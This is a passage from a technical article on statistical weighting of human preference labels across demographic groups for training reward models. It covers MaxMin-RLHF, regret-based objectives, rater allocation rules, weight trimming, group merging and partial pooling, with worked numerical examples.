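Some training methods try to improve the model for whichever group it serves worst. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) fits a separate reward model for each group. At each training step, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest average estimated reward and updates the language model to raise that group's reward. It chooses the group without accounting for how uncertain the estimates are.

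To see how often this could go wrong, suppose a developer measures the share of each group that prefers the new model's response to the old one's, using the 700, 280 and 20 raters in the invented pool. The group with the lowest observed share looks worst off. The table shows how often each group would look worst off, using a normal approximation.

| True shares in A, B, C | A looks worst | B looks worst | C looks worst |
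|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 60%, 60% | 26% | 29% | 45% |
| 55%, 60%, 60% | 63% | 5% | 32% |
| 60%, 60%, 50% | 10% | 12% | 78% |

When all three groups are equally satisfied, group C looks worst off 45% of the time and best off 45% of the time, because its estimate varies most. The lowest of the three observed shares averages about 55%, so the developer would typically see a shortfall of 5 points where none exists. In the second row, group A is worst off, but the developer would choose group C about a third of the time.

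Because the reward models stay fixed, an error in group C's model persists throughout training, and repeating the choice of group at every step does not average it out. The effect is limited because the algorithm switches to another group once group C's estimated reward overtakes that group's. Even with more raters, which group has the lowest reward would depend partly on how the developer sets the zero point of each reward model, because preference labels determine only differences between rewards.

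In Chakraborty and colleagues' larger experiment, 30 simulated users from each of two groups supplied the labels, so it did not test the method on a small group. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) varied the minority's share of the data. On film reviews with simulated preferences, the minority's average score under MaxMin-RLHF fell from 0.67 to 0.59 as its share fell from 20% to 1%. A model trained with the true rewards scored 0.81.

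Their alternative learns reward features from everyone's labels, then uses each group's labels to determine how much weight that group gives each feature. The next table compares the simulated minority's scores on mathematics problems, where this group preferred detailed explanations.

| Minority's share of the data | MaxMin-RLHF | Shared features |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.14 | 0.29 |
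| 10% | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Sharing features helped when the minority was small but did slightly worse once it reached 15%. MaxMin-RLHF scored better with 1% of the data than with 5%, which suggests results vary between training runs by much more than the published margins of 0.002 to 0.004.

Mukherjee and colleagues also derive how many labels are enough to identify the worst-off group. The number grows roughly with the inverse fourth power of the gap between that group and the next, so a gap half as large takes 16 times as many labels. The gap is the difference in how evenly the two groups' rewards would spread probability over the possible responses, and they argue that the worst-off group is the one with the most even spread. Flipped labels pull fitted rewards together and so make the spread more even, which means a group of careless raters could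 look worst off no matter how many raters it had.

Another of their results bounds the error in each group's estimated rewards in terms of the total number of labels, regardless of how many come from that group. This bound can't hold for very small groups, because only a group's own labels show how it weighs the shared features.

### Large losses and excess losses

Group Robust Preference Optimization selects the group with the largest training loss rather than the one with the lowest reward. This replaces one selection problem with another, because a group whose members disagree has a large loss even under the best model.

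For the question in the original example, the lowest possible loss, the average of −log(predicted probability of the label), is 0.69 for groups A and B and 0.50 for group C. Group B is evenly split, so any prediction other than 50% raises its loss. Minimising the largest loss therefore gives the two responses equal scores, which leaves group C's loss 0.19 above its minimum. Minimising the largest gap between a group's loss and its own minimum instead predicts that 37% prefer the first response, which keeps every group's loss within 0.07 of its minimum.

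Statisticians call this excess regret. *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (2022) gives an example with one noise-free group and one noisy group, in which minimising the largest loss leads to a worst-case regret of 0.21 and minimising regret directly leads to 0.03. *Minimax Regret Estimation for Generalizing Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with Multisite Data* (2024) similarly warns that a few noisy sites can dominate the fit in studies that combine several sites.

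Regret removes the penalty for disagreement within a group, but sampling noise remains. As *Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness* (2024) explains, the usual method estimates each group's minimum loss by fitting a model to that group alone. A model fitted to 20 labels fits the noise in them as well as the group's preferences, so the estimated minimum is too low and the estimated regret too high. For a single preference share, the overstatement is about 1 / (2n), which is 0.025 for group C and 0.0007 for group A, so small groups still get too much attention. The overstatement also grows with the number of parameters.

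Label errors cause similar trouble when a method gives more weight to individual examples with large losses. Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, point out that such methods give more weight to mislabelled images as well as to informative ones from minority groups. Their method instead weights each image by how closely it resembles a reference set with correct labels. To apply this to preferences, a developer would have to build the reference set by questioning some raters more carefully.

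### Guarantees for every group

Some methods do not need to identify the worst-off group from noisy estimates. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, train a policy that can respond differently to users from different groups. They prove that, in every group at once, no fixed mix of responses beats the policy by more than a small margin. Their survey of related work describes a method by Latham and Moharrami (2026) that sets minimum levels of welfare for protected groups named in advance.

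These guarantees still depend on the number of people in each group. Brodkey and colleagues' margin shrinks with the square root of the expected number of users sampled from the group, so it would be about six times as wide for a group of 20 as for one of 700. The formula's constants are also large, so with two responses, three groups and 95% confidence, it gives a margin above 8 for a group of 20. The margin is the probability of winning minus the probability of losing, which can't exceed 1, so the guarantee is uninformative for such a group. A margin of 0.1 would require more than 50,000 people from the group.

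The method performs much better in practice than in this worst case. Brodkey and colleagues tested it on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. For each group, they divided the welfare from the group's best fixed mix by the welfare the policy achieved. The ratio for the worst-off group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for a method that served everyone the same mix. Both figures are probably somewhat too high, because the calculation takes the largest ratio among six groups in test samples of about 340 people, and noise inflates a maximum. The comparison between the methods is more reliable because both were tested on the same samples.

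## Recruiting, trimming and merging groups to reduce the variance

The most direct way to increase the effective sample size is to recruit more people from underrepresented groups. Suppose a pool of 1,000 raters has 700 in group A, 280 in B and 20 in C, and an effective sample size of 660. Adding 40 raters to group C raises the effective sample size to 967, while adding 40 to group A raises it only to 673.

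*TS-Neyman* (2026), a paper on deciding where to sample next, gives the value of one more observation. If σ_h² is the variance of a label in group h, one more rater reduces the variance of the population estimate by

W_h² σ_h² / [n_h(n_h + 1)].

If the groups have equal label variances, the next rater from group C reduces the variance 47 times as much as the next rater from group A, so a developer could pay up to 47 times as much for the rater from group C. The ratio falls to about 5 once group C has 60 raters.

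### Dividing a fixed number of raters

A developer starting from scratch can choose how many raters to take from each group. The table compares the existing pool with three ways of dividing 1,000 raters among the groups. Standard errors are in percentage points, for preferences near an even split.

| Division | A, B, C | Design effect | Effective size | Standard error, C alone | Standard error, A − C |
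|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing pool | 700, 280, 20 | 1.51 | 660 | 11.2 | 11.3 |
| Proportional to population | 600, 280, 120 | 1.00 | 1,000 | 4.6 | 5.0 |
| Proportional to its square root | 469, 321, 210 | 1.08 | 926 | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Equal | 333 each | 1.36 | 736 | 2.7 | 3.9 |

Each division is the best one for a different target. To see why, suppose the developer wants to minimise a sum of the form Σ_h c_h / n_h while keeping Σ_h n_h = n. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) solves this with a Lagrange multiplier λ. Setting the derivative for each group to zero gives

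−c_h / n_h² + λ = 0, so n_h ∝ √c_h.

For estimating the population's preference with equal label variances, c_h is W_h² and the solution is proportional allocation. For estimating individual groups' preferences when all groups matter equally, c_h is the same for every group and the solution is equal allocation. Setting c_h = W_h weights the variance of each group's estimate by its population share and gives square-root allocation. This suits a developer who wants good estimates for individual groups but cares more about larger groups.

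Hadfield and Konya use a second index, meant for planning surveys, to score samples against the square-root target. They say this target minimises the largest relative error across groups when a group's variance is proportional to its size. If the groups' averages are similar, though, minimising that error leads to proportional allocation, so minimising the weighted average of the groups' variances is a better justification for the target.

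Mixing the proportional and equal allocations is a simpler compromise, and *Sample allocation for efficient model-based small area estimation* lists it among the standard methods. An even mix takes 227 raters from group C and has a design effect of 1.09, almost the same as the square-root rule. Square-root allocation reduces the effective sample size by 7% and the variance of group C's own estimate by 43%, which seems worthwhile if the developer plans to report on single groups at all.

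### Neyman allocation

When label variances differ between groups, the variance of the population estimate is Σ_h W_h² σ_h² / n_h. Setting c_h = W_h² σ_h² gives the rule that Jerzy Neyman published in 1934:

n_h ∝ W_h σ_h.

Groups that are large or divided get more raters. If 90% of groups A and B prefer the first response but group C is evenly split, σ_h is 0.3 for A and B and 0.5 for C, and the best division of 1,000 raters is 556 from A, 259 from B and 185 from C.

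Label errors fit into the same rule. Correcting for a known flip rate ε_h divides the standard deviation of a label by 1 − 2ε_h, so

n_h ∝ W_h √(θ′_h(1 − θ′_h)) / (1 − 2ε_h),

where θ′_h is the observed share. Suppose every group is evenly split and only group C has flips, at a rate of 20%. Its standard deviation rises from 0.5 to 0.83, and the best division is again 556, 259 and 185.

In both examples, Neyman allocation lowers the variance by only about 4% compared with proportional allocation. The gain is small because a moderate change in a reasonable allocation hardly affects the variance. Unlike proportional allocation, Neyman allocation also requires a developer to estimate σ_h beforehand, and σ_h changes from question to question.

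Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tested allocation rules on existing human judgements, including three sets of preference data. They stratified items by an automatic judge's score, rather than raters by demographic group, and revealed only the labels each rule required. Unequal allocation sometimes reduced the error, but increased it when the judge's score was confident and people disagreed. Learning the allocation from a pilot sample and adjusting it towards the score-based allocation beat using the scores alone in only one of eight preference configurations. They recommend starting with proportional sampling within strata, and the argument also applies to demographic groups, where a pilot would often include only a handful of people from the smallest group.

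### Recruitment costs and sources

If a rater from group h costs k_h, the same derivation with a fixed budget gives n_h ∝ W_h σ_h / √k_h. A group whose raters cost four times as much gets half as many as it otherwise would.

Developers can't always recruit raters by group, because they may learn a rater's group only from a questionnaire. They can still choose among recruitment sources with different mixes of groups. *Learning from Biased and Costly Data Sources* (Harding, Singh and Kandasamy, 2026) gives an example with two clinics and a budget of $1,000, in a state where a quarter of adults are physically active. The rural clinic has the same mix as the state and costs $2 per person. The urban clinic costs $1 per person, but 80% of its patients are active.

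| Plan | People measured | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| All urban | 1,000 | 346 |
| All rural | 500 | 500 |
| 152 urban, 424 rural | 576 | 529 |

The best plan is to deliberately collect a skewed sample and correct it with post-stratification weights. Harding and colleagues prove that, for large budgets, maximising the effective sample size in this way gives the smallest worst-case error possible with any plan and estimator. They assume that people in the same group answer alike on average, whichever source they come from. This assumption is questionable for raters, since members of group C on a specialist panel may answer differently from those on a general crowdwork site.

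Recruiting in waves is another practical method. After an unbalanced first round for Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues ran a second one aimed at under-represented groups. They wanted to match each country's generative AI users rather than all its residents, so the population shares W_h were shares of those users. A developer needs to choose the target population before deciding which groups are under-represented.

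Some developers use a language model to simulate most of the labels and must decide which people to pay for the rest. In simulations with two groups making up 90% and 10% of the data, *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) directed more human annotation to the group that the model predicted less well. The allocation differed most from uniform sampling when the smaller group was under 10% of the data and the model's error rates for the two groups differed by more than 20 points.

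Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, choose which labels to buy by multiplying each label's expected gain in accuracy by two priorities, one for people whose preferences the simulated labels represent badly and one for a group that the developer designates. They prove that maximising average accuracy can leave a group badly served even when the budget could have met every group's minimum, and that suitable group weights avoid this. In their experiment, buying 20% of the true labels closed 75–86% of the gap in average prediction quality between training only on simulated labels and training only on true ones. The "true" preferences were also synthetic, so the result may not hold for real people.

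### When weighting lowers the total error

Suppose the developer can't recruit anyone else and has to choose between the plain count and the weighted estimate. The plain count has a bias of Σ_h (a_h − W_h)θ_h. In the invented pool, group B already has the right share, so this is 0.1 × (θ_A − θ_C). If group C's raters are typical of the group, the weighted estimate has no bias, but its variance is larger by (σ² / n) × (design effect − 1). Weighting therefore lowers the total error when

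[Σ_h (a_h − W_h)θ_h]² > (σ² / n) × (design effect − 1).

With σ² = 0.25, n = 1,000 and a design effect of 1.514, the right-hand side is 0.000129. The left-hand side is 0.01 × (θ_A − θ_C)², so weighting helps when groups A and C differ by more than 11.3 percentage points. With ten times as many raters in the same proportions, this threshold falls to 3.6 points.

A gap of 11.3 points is small compared with the noise in individual labels. If A and B agree and C differs from both by that much, group membership explains about 0.5% of the variance. The break-even gap is even smaller for an average over many questions, falling to 3.1 points if each rater answers 40 questions and the intraclass correlation is 0.05.

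In the original example, A and C differ by 35 points. The total error is 3.8 points without weights and 1.8 with them.

The developer has to estimate the gap from the same labels, and Bell and Cohen (2007), in *Comment*, explain why this favours weighting. Discussing the related problem of fitting a regression to an unrepresentative sample, they observe that the break-even gap is roughly as large as the uncertainty in the estimated gap. In the invented pool, the standard error of the difference between A and C equals the break-even gap of 11.3 points, because the 10-point mismatch multiplies both the bias and the added noise and so cancels. Even if the observed difference were zero, a 95% interval would run from −22 to 22 points, so the developer could not rule out a gap large enough for weighting to help. Bell and Cohen conclude that one should correct for the bias unless strong prior evidence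 shows that the gap is very small.

*Worth Weighting?* (2017) examined survey experiments, which measure how much a treatment changes people's answers, and found that weights significantly increased uncertainty with little sign that they reduced total error. The weights in those experiments predicted the outcomes poorly. Preference labels could behave similarly on questions of style or accuracy, where demographic groups have little reason to differ. On questions about religion or politics, the case for weighting by default is much stronger.

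### Capping the largest weights

Weight trimming is a compromise between full weights and none. It replaces every weight above a cap with the cap, then rescales all the weights so that their total is unchanged. If the developer caps group C's weight at 3 instead of 6, the effective sample size rises from 660 to 907, but group C's share of the total weight falls from 12% to 6.4%.

*Construction of Weights in Surveys* (Haziza and Beaumont, 2017) describes a slightly different version, which passes the excess only to the untrimmed weights. Group C's weight then stays at exactly 3, the group's share is 6%, and the effective sample size is 921.

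The next table gives the total error when groups A and B agree and group C differs. It uses the first version of the cap and a label variance of 0.25 in every group.

| Difference between C and the rest | No weights | Cap of 3 | Full weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 1.58 | 1.66 | 1.95 |
| 10 points | 1.87 | 1.75 | 1.95 |
| 20 points | 2.55 | 2.00 | 1.95 |
| 30 points | 3.39 | 2.37 | 1.95 |

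The cap is better than full weights until group C differs from the rest by about 18 points. With 10,000 raters, that threshold drops to about 6 points. A cap that suits a small pilot may therefore be worse than full weights in the full dataset.

Capping can also change which response wins. In the original example, the first response has 52.9% of the unweighted vote, 49.4% with full weights and 51.3% with the cap, so the cap restores its majority.

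*Approaches to Improving Survey-Weighted Estimates* (Chen, Elliott and colleagues, 2017) and *Methods and Issues in Trimming Extreme Weights in Sample Surveys* (Potter and Zheng) review several rules for choosing a cap. The simplest sets the cap at a multiple of the mean weight. Chen, Elliott and colleagues used 3 in their simulations, while *Health Estimate Differences Between Six Independent Web Surveys* (2023) used 10 and called this moderate. A rule from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a US school testing programme, caps each weight at √(10 × mean of the squared weights) and repeats until no weight exceeds the limit. A third rule fits a theoretical distribution to the weights and caps any that would occur less than 1% of the time. A fourth sets the cap at the median plus four or five times the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles.

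The table applies them to the invented pool, passing the excess to groups A and B.

| Rule | Cap | Group C's share of total weight | Effective size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times the mean | None needed | 12% | 660 |
| Fitted distribution, first pass | 3.7 | 7.4% | About 870 |
| NAEP, repeated | 3.3 | 6.7% | 896 |
| Three times the mean | 3 | 6% | 921 |
| Median plus five interquartile ranges | 1.6 | 3.1% | 989 |

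The last rule removes nearly all of the weighting. It suits surveys in which almost everyone has a different weight. Here 98% of the raters have a weight of either 0.857 or 1, so the interquartile range is tiny and any larger weight counts as extreme.

None of these rules uses the labels, although the bias from trimming depends on them. Frank Potter's minimum-error method uses them to estimate the squared bias for each possible cap, based on how far the cap moves the estimate, with an allowance for chance. It then selects the cap with the lowest estimated total error. In the original example, it would select full weights over a cap of 3. If 10 of group C's 20 raters, rather than 4, had chosen the first response, it would select the cap. However, the method gives each question its own weights, whereas a reward model normally needs one weight per rater. With 20 raters, the estimated bias is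 also very noisy.

Trimming has mixed results. NCES, the US agency for education statistics, trims large school weights, presuming that the reduction in variance outweighs the added bias. Potter and Zheng tested this by drawing 1,000 samples of 1,000 census tracts and estimating five quantities. Trimming lowered the total error for the three quantities that were weakly correlated with the weights, but could raise it when the correlation was stronger. In preference data, the labels are strongly correlated with the weights when the under-represented groups disagree with everyone else.

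Chen, Elliott and colleagues concluded from their simulations that trimming to deal with outliers is seldom effective for estimating an average. They also drew a sample of 200 Texas schools to estimate the average number of pupils receiving free lunches. The true average was 325. A standard weighted average gave 372, and capping the weights at three times their mean gave 375.

### Merging small groups

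A developer can instead merge a small group with another and give everyone in the combined group the same weight. *Prevalence and trend estimation from observational data with highly variable post-stratification weights* (2016) points out that trimming is a special case of merging, because every group above the cap gets the same weight.

The effect of merging group C depends on which group it joins. If it joins group B, the combined group has 40% of the population and 300 raters, each with a weight of 1.33. The effective sample size rises to 955, but 93% of the combined group's labels come from group B, so B's preferences largely replace C's. The merge lowers the total error only if B and C differ by less than about 12 points.

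| Treatment of group C | Share of total weight | Influence per member, relative to an equal say | Effective size | Estimate in the original example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full weights | 12% | 100% | 660 | 49.4% |
| Cap of 3, all weights rescaled | 6.4% | 53% | 907 | 51.3% |
| Merge with B | 2.7% | 22% | 955 | 52.2% |
| Merge with A | 2% | 17% | 1,000 | 52.9% |

Merging two small groups with each other does less damage. Suppose group C consisted of two halves, each 6% of the population, with 15 and 5 raters. Weighting the halves separately would give their raters weights of 4 and 12 and an effective sample size of 570. Merging them gives every rater in the group a weight of 6, restores the effective sample size to 660 and keeps their joint share at 12%. Merging raises the total error only if the two halves differ by more than about 26 points.

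Elliott (2008), in *Model averaging methods for weight trimming*, averages over many possible mergers instead of choosing one. According to Chen, Elliott and colleagues, mergers count for more in the average when the data make them more probable. The method improved most on full weights when the weights had little to do with the answers.

### The case for full weights

Total error does not distinguish bias from noise, but they affect people differently. Hadfield and Konya start from the principle that each person should count equally, whatever their nationality or influence. A cap of 3 violates this principle for every member of group C, including the vast majority who never had a chance to take part. It gives them less say because the developer recruited too few of them, which is not a good reason. The bias also shifts results away from C's view on every question where C disagrees with the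 rest, so it does not average out across questions as some of the noise does.

But full weights give group C an equal say only on average over the samples that a developer might have drawn. If the 20 people sampled from group C are unusual, full weights amplify views that most of the group doesn't hold. An estimate with capped weights may then be closer to what everyone wants, including group C.

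This reply is convincing when the groups probably differ little, or when a group has so few raters that one person could change the result. It is weaker for a group of 20 raters on questions that divide the population, because a cap on the weights reliably moves the answer towards the majority's. Full weights are the better default in that case, with the capped estimate published alongside. A developer who has a reason to depart from equal representation can do so openly by changing the target shares W_h. For example, Hadfield and Konya mention a survey on climate adaptation that weights countries by their vulnerability.

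### Partial pooling

Partial pooling keeps the population shares but moves each group's estimate towards the overall average, by an amount that depends on how many raters the group has. In the simplest version that Chen, Elliott and colleagues describe, the group's own average gets a weight of n_h / (n_h + σ² / κ²), where κ is the typical size of true differences between groups, and the overall average gets the rest. If κ is 10 points, group C's own average gets 44% of the weight and its estimated share moves from 20% to 38%, while group A's moves by less than 0.1 points. The population estimate becomes 51.6%. Group C's estimate varies much less from sample to sample because it also uses the other 980 raters, but a small group with unusual preferences will look more like everyone else than it really is. The result also depends on κ, which can barely be estimated from three groups. If κ were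 20 points, group C's share would be 28%. HUMAINE's hierarchical model uses partial pooling. The further training on minority labels that Zhao and colleagues tested does something similar for reward models, but it has no rule for how far the model should move.

### What a developer should report

Readers can check the weighting only if the developer publishes each group's population share, number of raters and weight, along with the source and date of the population figures. If the developer capped weights or merged groups, the report should state the rule used and give the estimates with and without that change. In the invented pool, the two estimates fall on opposite sides of 50%.

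The report should include the effective sample size alongside the number of raters, both overall and for each group. An overall figure of 660 could make the data seem informative about every group, even though group C's figure is 20. Hadfield and Konya's index of demographic fit is a useful addition. The report should also mention any raters excluded because their groups have no population figures, and any groups with no raters.

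Reports of label counts should also give the number of raters. If every rater in the invented pool answers 40 questions, the 20 people in group C supply 800 labels. With an intraclass correlation of 0.05, those labels are equivalent to about 271 independent ones. The spread of labels per rater is also useful, since a few prolific raters lower the effective number further.

The developer should calculate intervals by bootstrapping raters separately within each group. In the original example, this gives 49.4%, with a 95% interval of roughly 46–53%. For a reward model, retraining twenty times would estimate a standard error to within about 16%, which is enough to tell whether a difference between two models is larger than the noise from recruiting. These intervals are a little too narrow for very small groups, and they don't account for bias from trimming, merging or unrepresentative volunteers.
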